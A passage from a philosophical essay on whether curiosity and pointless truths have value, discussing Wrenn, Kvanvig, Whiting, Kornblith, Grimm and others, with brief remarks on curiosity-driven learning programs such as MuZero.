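No real mind can calculate exactly what every unknown fact might be worth, so in practice it must rely on rough estimates or a rough drive. Work on learning programs suggests that a drive can be a good approximation. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng about a learner that gets a bonus for doing things it has rarely done before. The time this learner takes to catch up with an ideal planner grows only moderately with the size of the problem. It only has to count how often it has tried each action, while the ideal planner has to consider everything it might learn.

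Judging which facts are useful before learning them is better than learning everything only if the judgements are accurate enough and take little enough effort. In the earlier model of the two dispositions, one fact in a hundred was useful, and a useful fact was worth 500 times the effort of learning it. A creature that could tell perfectly which facts were useful would do better than one that learned everything, provided that judging a fact took less than 99% of the effort of learning it. If it recognised 90% of the useful facts and wrongly picked out 10% of the useless ones, judging would have to take less than about 39% of that effort. If it recognised only 80% of the useful facts, it would do better to learn everything, even if judging took no effort.

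A built-in drive to inquire is most useful when an inquiry takes little effort, and planning is most useful when it takes a lot. Deciding whether to glance behind a bush takes about as long as glancing, so a creature that is simply inclined to look loses very little. When an inquiry would take a month, it is worth thinking for a minute about whether to begin.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a planner needn't judge every bush separately. It can work out once that quick glances are worthwhile and then glance at everything. This policy would work much like a drive, but the planner could change it in a day if glancing stopped being useful, whereas an inborn drive might take many generations to change. The planner would still need enough experience to find a good policy. A kitten can't inherit what its mother learned about hunting, but people can copy an AI system along with everything it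 has learned, so its copies could all draw on the same experience instead of starting from nothing.

A creature may also need curiosity to become a good planner. An infant can't estimate how often odd facts prove useful, since she has hardly learned any facts yet. The program MuZero, which could plan its moves, scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge because it never came across a reward to plan for. A creature might therefore be born curious and later judge information so well that curiosity no longer helped it. By then, however, it might value truth for its own sake, and so have a reason to keep the desire.

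## Whether anyone has reason to want pointless truths

A mind that values truth for its own sake has a reason to keep the desire, since without it the mind would end up with fewer truths. But a miser has the same kind of reason to go on loving money, and money is good only for what it buys. The desire for truth may be like the miser's, or true beliefs may have final value and so be worth having for their own sake. Pointless truths are the best test, because they bring no other benefit that we could mistake for the value of truth. (Many of the philosophers in this debate write of "intrinsic" value, which some distinguish from final value, but the distinction makes no difference to the arguments here.)

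### Truths that would cost nothing

Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch think that even the most trivial truth is worth having. Kvanvig agrees that nobody should spend an afternoon finding out whether the number of blades in a lawn is prime, but only because people have limited time and more pressing needs. According to Wrenn, he asks us to consider what state of mind would be ideal for someone with no unmet needs and no limits on what they can think about. Kvanvig thinks it would include omniscience, and points out that theologians have thought so for millennia. An omniscient being would know whether the number of blades is prime, so on his view knowing this must be worth something. Lynch similarly holds that if believing the truth had no drawbacks, it would be good to believe everything that is true.

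Kvanvig also appeals to pure research. People explore the universe just to find out what is there, and they seem justified in doing so. He argues that if truth were good only for its further benefits, they would have no reason to pursue research with no expected benefits.

Wrenn compares an imaginary being that believes every truth with one that believes every truth that matters in some way but has no opinion on pointless questions, such as how many blades of grass are in a lawn. He grants that the first being seems better, and only pointless truths could make the difference.

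Other philosophers doubt that omniscience shows much about ordinary beliefs. Whiting, in *The Good and the True (or the Bad and the False)*, points out that even if it is good to believe every truth, it doesn't follow that it is good to believe any particular one. A library might value a complete run of a newspaper but have no use for a single copy. He adds that if God created and sustains the universe, perhaps no truth is trivial for God, though many are for us. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, observes that theologians have traditionally counted simplicity, in the sense of not being complex, among God's perfections too, though being simple in that way would be disastrous for a human being.

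In *Desiring the Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, Piller imagines a bored prisoner who counts the bricks in his cell and concludes that there are more than 2,000. Long after his release, he hears that he was right and doesn't care. He might care if he had doubted his ability to count, but then he would be pleased about his ability rather than the bricks. This is awkward for Kvanvig and Lynch, because the prisoner has already done the counting and gives up nothing by believing the result. They could reply that the belief has some value, but too little for him to notice.

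### How much a pointless truth could be worth

Wrenn starts from how small this value would have to be. If we can detect it only when nothing else is at stake, he says, it is "the merest quantum of value". Even finding out about a lawn takes time, so to imagine learning the truth without any net loss, we have to suppose that the pleasure of finding out exactly balances the effort.

Wrenn then asks how much people ought to give up for pointless truths. If beauty and pleasure are both good in themselves, someone who wouldn't give up one more bite of chocolate cake to save the Mona Lisa makes a mistake about their value. He can't find a similar mistake about pointless truths. His example is the ratio of Smiths in Smithville, Tennessee, to Joneses in Jonesboro, Arkansas. One person might put up with three minutes of mild discomfort to learn it and another with only three seconds, but neither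 values truth too much or too little.

Wrenn rejects the suggestion that truth is a different kind of good that we can't compare with pleasure or beauty, so that there is no right amount of either to give up for it. If a genie offered to tell you the number of blades of grass in your lawn in return for destroying every trace of the Mona Lisa, the truth would obviously not be worth it. So we can sometimes compare truth with other goods, and it is worth less than they are.

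His last step concerns large numbers of truths. Suppose that each pointless truth has the same value $v$, and that a ten-minute headache is bad enough to cancel out an amount of value $h$. Then $n$ pointless truths are worth the headache whenever

$$nv > h$$

If $h$ is 10 and $v$ is only a millionth, more than ten million truths would be enough to outweigh the headache. However small $v$ is, some number of truths would be enough, unless $v$ is zero. Wrenn thinks that no number would be enough, and that someone who refused the headache would not be making a mistake even if it would bring her a billion pointless truths. He thinks the best explanation is that pointless truths have no value at all.

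One objection to this step is that each truth might add less value than the one before. If the first were worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, the total would never exceed 2. Wrenn rejects this because he thinks a thing's value in itself shouldn't depend on how many similar things a person has. People may also fail to grasp how large a billion is, in which case their reluctance to suffer for a billion truths is weak evidence. Wrenn admits that very faint and brief pleasures are also a hard case for his comparison.

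Truth might also work as a tie-breaker, with a value that counts only when everything else is equal. No number of pointless truths would then be worth a headache, but the being who believed every truth would still be slightly better than the one who believed only those that mattered. This would also explain an intuition that Wrenn credits to Justin Fisher. If a 99% chance and a 100% chance of gaining a pointless truth both take no effort, it seems a mistake to prefer the 99% chance. In practice, though, a tie-breaking value would hardly ever matter, since it would never give anyone a reason to make an effort to learn a pointless truth.

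Wrenn thinks we can explain these intuitions without supposing that truth has even this much value. Caring about truth for its own sake benefits people in other ways. For example, pure research leads to useful inventions, and many people enjoy finding things out. The intuitions could also come from evaluative conditioning, or from the nature of belief. Some philosophers think belief by definition aims at truth, as chess by definition aims at checkmate. Checkmate has no value in itself, but it seems worth achieving for its own sake while you are playing. Similarly, a complete set of true beliefs might seem worth having whenever you think of yourself as a believer.

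### What an evolutionary origin would show

If natural selection gave people a general desire for truth, Wrenn can add another explanation of why pointless truths seem worth having. People who wanted truth for its own sake would have left more descendants because some of the truths they found were useful, whether or not the useless ones had any value. Their descendants would feel that pointless truths are worth having even if they aren't, so the feeling is poor evidence of their value.

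This strengthens Wrenn's case only a little. It depends on a disputed claim about human evolution, and he already has explanations that don't depend on that claim. It also can't show that truth has no final value. We can use natural selection to explain why people hate pain without assuming that pain is bad, but that hardly shows that pain isn't bad.

More importantly, the same reasoning undermines Wrenn's own evidence. People who put up with headaches for useless facts would probably have left fewer descendants, so selection would have favoured a desire for truth that easily gave way to pain. People would then feel entitled to refuse the ten-minute headache even if a billion pointless truths were worth much more than avoiding it. If an evolutionary origin discredits the feeling that omniscience is better, it discredits this feeling too, which leaves the question of value open with less evidence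 on both sides.

The origin of the desire can still affect what a particular person has reason to do. Wrenn borrows C. S. Peirce's phrase "irritation of doubt" for the discomfort of an unanswered question. He argues that the more relief or pleasure an answer would bring someone, the more she should be willing to give up for it. By his definition, the truth is then not pointless for her, because it brings her a benefit other than being true. If selection made people enjoy finding things out, it gave them reasons to learn many truths that have no practical use. But these reasons come from the enjoyment, so they don't apply to anyone who finds the question boring.

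Wrenn doesn't conclude that people should care less about truth. To do so, he would have to assume that people should care about something for its own sake only if it has value in itself, and he hesitates to accept that. Caring about truth makes people curious and watchful for errors, and he thinks these attitudes may be good for us, or even unavoidable.

### Whether every goal gives a reason to want truth

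Even if truth isn't valuable for its own sake, people might have reason to want it on every subject because it helps them get whatever else they want. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argued for something like this in reply to Stich's claim that beliefs with certain truth-like properties would serve us as well as true beliefs, or better. According to *The Value of True Belief* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, Kornblith wanted to explain standards of good belief by appealing only to things that science studies. He held that true beliefs best help people achieve their goals, whatever those are. If so, anyone with even one goal has a reason to form beliefs in ways that lead to truth.

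Stich proposed that we judge ways of forming beliefs by how well they promote everything we value for its own sake. Suppose we value only happiness and have to choose between two toasters. We could aim for a true belief about which toaster would serve us better, or for whichever belief would make us happiest. Kornblith objected that we wouldn't learn from the second method which toaster would serve us better, only which belief about them would make us happiest.

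The handout calls this argument baffling, because the happiness that a belief brings includes the happiness of owning the toaster it leads us to buy. Suppose the better toaster would bring 10 units of happiness and the worse one 4, but we would get 2 more units from believing that the worse one was better, perhaps because a friend designed it. The false belief would bring 6 units in all and the true belief 10, so both methods lead to the true belief. If the pleasure of holding the false belief were 8 units instead, that belief would bring 12 in all and the second method would do better, and by definition it can never do worse.

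Kornblith argues more convincingly, however, that somebody has to evaluate the options accurately. We couldn't know that the false belief would bring 12 units without true beliefs about both toasters and about our own feelings. Even a person who wants pleasant illusions needs some truths to choose among them.

This shows that everyone needs truths that bear on their choices, but Kornblith would have to show that everyone needs every truth. The handout imagines someone whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in Harvard Yard. She seems to have no use for the truth about the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets. Kornblith could reply that all beliefs are connected, so an error anywhere may spread, but he would have to explain how an error about infinite sets could affect a count of grass.

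Piller draws a more limited conclusion from similar premises. He thinks we need truth because we want to act well, which requires an accurate picture of our situation. He therefore restricts a person's interest in truth to questions that she finds interesting in some way. He quotes the philosopher Jane Heal, who thought that making beliefs match facts for no further purpose would be like finding a suitable gnome for every garden and a garden for every gnome.

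### Evidence about things that don't matter

In 2003 the philosopher Thomas Kelly objected to the view that reasons for belief come from people's goals. He argued that many trivial truths serve none of a person's goals, yet evidence still bears on what she should believe about them. In an example from Grimm, a patient waiting for the doctor counts the specks of dust on a coffee table and concludes that there are 53. If he counted carelessly, his belief is unjustified, just as it would be if he had been counting pills.

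Sometimes knowing a truth would even frustrate a person's goals. In his MIT doctoral dissertation, *The true, the good and the justified*, Gélineau (2025) argues that we should prefer not to know the private thoughts in a friend's diary, even if learning them took no effort. Suppose you avoid looking, but a page blows open in front of you and you read that your friend can't stand your cooking. Learning this served none of your goals, but you now have a good reason to believe it.

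Kornblith's defenders could reply that because nobody can tell in advance which truths will be useful, everyone has a reason to adopt a general policy of following the evidence on every subject, even dust and diaries. This reply applies the reasoning of the evolutionary argument to the question of what people should do.

Gélineau considers a version of this reply and answers that we can often know that a truth will never be useful. How far this limits the policy depends on how reliable such judgements are. In the earlier model, learning facts was worthwhile when more than one in 500 proved useful. By that standard, truths that people feel sure are useless are still worth learning if one in a hundred turns out to be useful, but not if only one in a thousand does. The policy can therefore apply to truths that people merely think are useless. It gives no reason to seek a truth that someone knows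 to be useless, such as the river level on the last morning before everyone leaves the valley, except perhaps to keep up a good habit.

The policy gives a better reason to believe carefully than to seek out truths. Believing what you have just seen takes no effort, and a person who believed whatever she liked about trivial matters might soon do the same about important ones. But counting the blades of grass on a lawn takes a month, and people can be careful about evidence without doing it.

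Even so, the policy doesn't fully answer Kelly. Suppose the patient has counted the specks carefully but would like there to be an even number, and he could believe for a minute that there were 54 without weakening his good habits. He would lose nothing, but he would be going against his evidence. This seems to be a mistake, and the reason can't be that the policy would have served him better. Whether a person should follow the evidence seems not to depend on what they want.

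This kind of reason doesn't help show that anyone should want pointless truths. The patient's count gives him a reason to believe there are 53 specks rather than 54, but he had no reason to start counting. Good's theorem doesn't give him one either, since evidence that can't change a decision has no value under it.

### Reasons to avoid error

Some philosophers think the value of truth comes from morality or from the nature of belief. Paul Horwich defends a minimalist theory, on which there is little more to the concept of truth than equivalences such as "the claim that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white". His critics object that such a thin concept can't explain why truth is valuable. In *Is truth a normative concept?*, Horwich (2018) argues that it isn't. Lee (2020), in *Horwich on the Value of Truth*, explains that Horwich instead bases the value of true beliefs on a separate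 principle, that we ought to want our beliefs to be true, and holds that this value is moral.

Lee agrees with Horwich about the concept of truth, but argues that standards specific to belief and knowledge explain the value of true beliefs better than morality does. Whiting gives a reason to agree with Lee. If all true beliefs are valuable, they are valuable whatever they are about. But a hermit who miscounts his own grass wrongs nobody, and it is hard to see what moral value a true belief about the length of a hair could have.

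But if the value of truth comes only from standards for belief, we can ask why anyone should care about meeting them. Piller points out that wearing the right shoe on the left foot is incorrect, but might still be a good idea if it amuses the children and isn't too uncomfortable. Similarly, the incorrectness of a false belief may not give anyone a reason to avoid it. Kelly's cases suggest that beliefs are not quite like shoes, since a person can't treat evidence as something to follow only when it suits her. But they don't show that being right about the dust makes her any better off.

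Whiting proposes that false beliefs are always bad in one respect, although true ones are not always good. He compares having no opinion on two trivial questions with having one true belief and one false belief about them, and thinks that having no opinion is surely preferable. If true beliefs were as good as false ones are bad, neither option would be better. Lynch takes it as a truism that nobody likes to be wrong, and infers that people value believing the truth. But as Whiting points out, someone might dislike losing a race because it is embarrassing and dislike winning just as much because of the attention. Someone who only wants to avoid being wrong about how many blades of grass a lawn has can do so by having no opinion.

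However, the headache test seems to count against Whiting as much as it does against Kvanvig. Suppose you had a thousand harmless false beliefs about other people's lawns, and could get rid of them all by enduring a ten-minute headache. Refusing doesn't seem to be a mistake. Wrenn imagines carefully counting the blades of grass on his lawn while a prankster steals one, so that his belief is justified but off by one. He doesn't find it obvious that an unjustified true belief would be better. Pointless errors may therefore be no worse than pointless truths are good. Even if Whiting is right that error is bad, that gives us a reason to be careful about what we believe, and a slight reason not to form opinions on trivial subjects at all.

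### Curiosity and the questions worth asking

A reason to find out must come from somewhere else, and Grimm thinks it comes from curiosity. If you notice a sheet of paper lying face down on your desk in a library, you will probably turn it over. Kvanvig would say you do this because you have a general interest in truth. Grimm objects that such an interest should also lead you to count the specks of dust on the desk.

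He compares truth to reading. Someone may want to read *Don Quixote* for its own sake, because it is funny and moving, without seeing any value in reading the small print in a shop's catalogue. Similarly, people can want the answer to one question for its own sake and see no value in the answer to another. This weakens Kvanvig's argument from pure research. Astronomers may be justified in studying the origin of the universe because that question is worth asking, even if they don't value the truth about lawns.

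Grimm separates two kinds of curiosity. People wonder what a stranger in a café is reading largely because other people's affairs might affect their own. They wonder why the tide is sometimes high and sometimes low because they are puzzled that it isn't always the same. He regards only the second as purely intellectual. This kind of curiosity may have limits even though any subject can raise questions of the form "why this rather than that?" There can be endless interesting questions and still many uninteresting ones, just as the even numbers go on for ever without including the odd ones.

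But a question's form can't be what makes it interesting. "Why are there 53 specks rather than 54?" has the same form as the question about the tides, and presumably has an answer, but almost nobody finds it puzzling. So Grimm's account makes the value of a truth depend on what actually puzzles people. Gélineau objects that some truths, such as whether God exists, would matter even if nobody were curious about them, and that curiosity about a friend's diary doesn't make its contents worth knowing.

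Gélineau concludes that truths matter for many reasons. Some are useful, some satisfy curiosity, and others matter because of a person's responsibilities. For example, a landlord who skims a fire safety report without forming a belief about whether her building is safe has neglected a truth she ought to care about. Gélineau also discusses Andrew Reisner's view that true beliefs directly make a person's life go better. Imagine two people with exactly the same experiences, one of whom lives in a simulated world. Most of us would rather be the one outside the simulation. Gélineau accepts that being in touch with reality is part of a good life, but denies that every additional truth makes a life better, and again gives the diary as a counterexample.

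None of these reasons applies to a lawn that nobody needs to know about or finds interesting. Gélineau can still explain why a belief based on a careless count of its blades would be unjustified, because he holds that some standards for belief don't depend on the value of truth. These standards come from the proper working of the processes by which people form and revise beliefs, which can go wrong on any subject.

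Counting blades of grass could also be worth doing even if the number isn't worth knowing. Whiting denies that merely considering a trivial question can make its answer valuable, because he thinks a pursuit gets its value from its end. He allows that some theories of value may disagree, and games seem to support them, since people have good reason to play chess although checkmate is worth nothing in itself. Similarly, someone might count the grass in her garden because she enjoys slow, careful work outdoors. If her neighbour already knows the number, she may ask him not to tell her, as people do when they are halfway through a crossword, but she would have no reason to ask this if she wanted only the truth.
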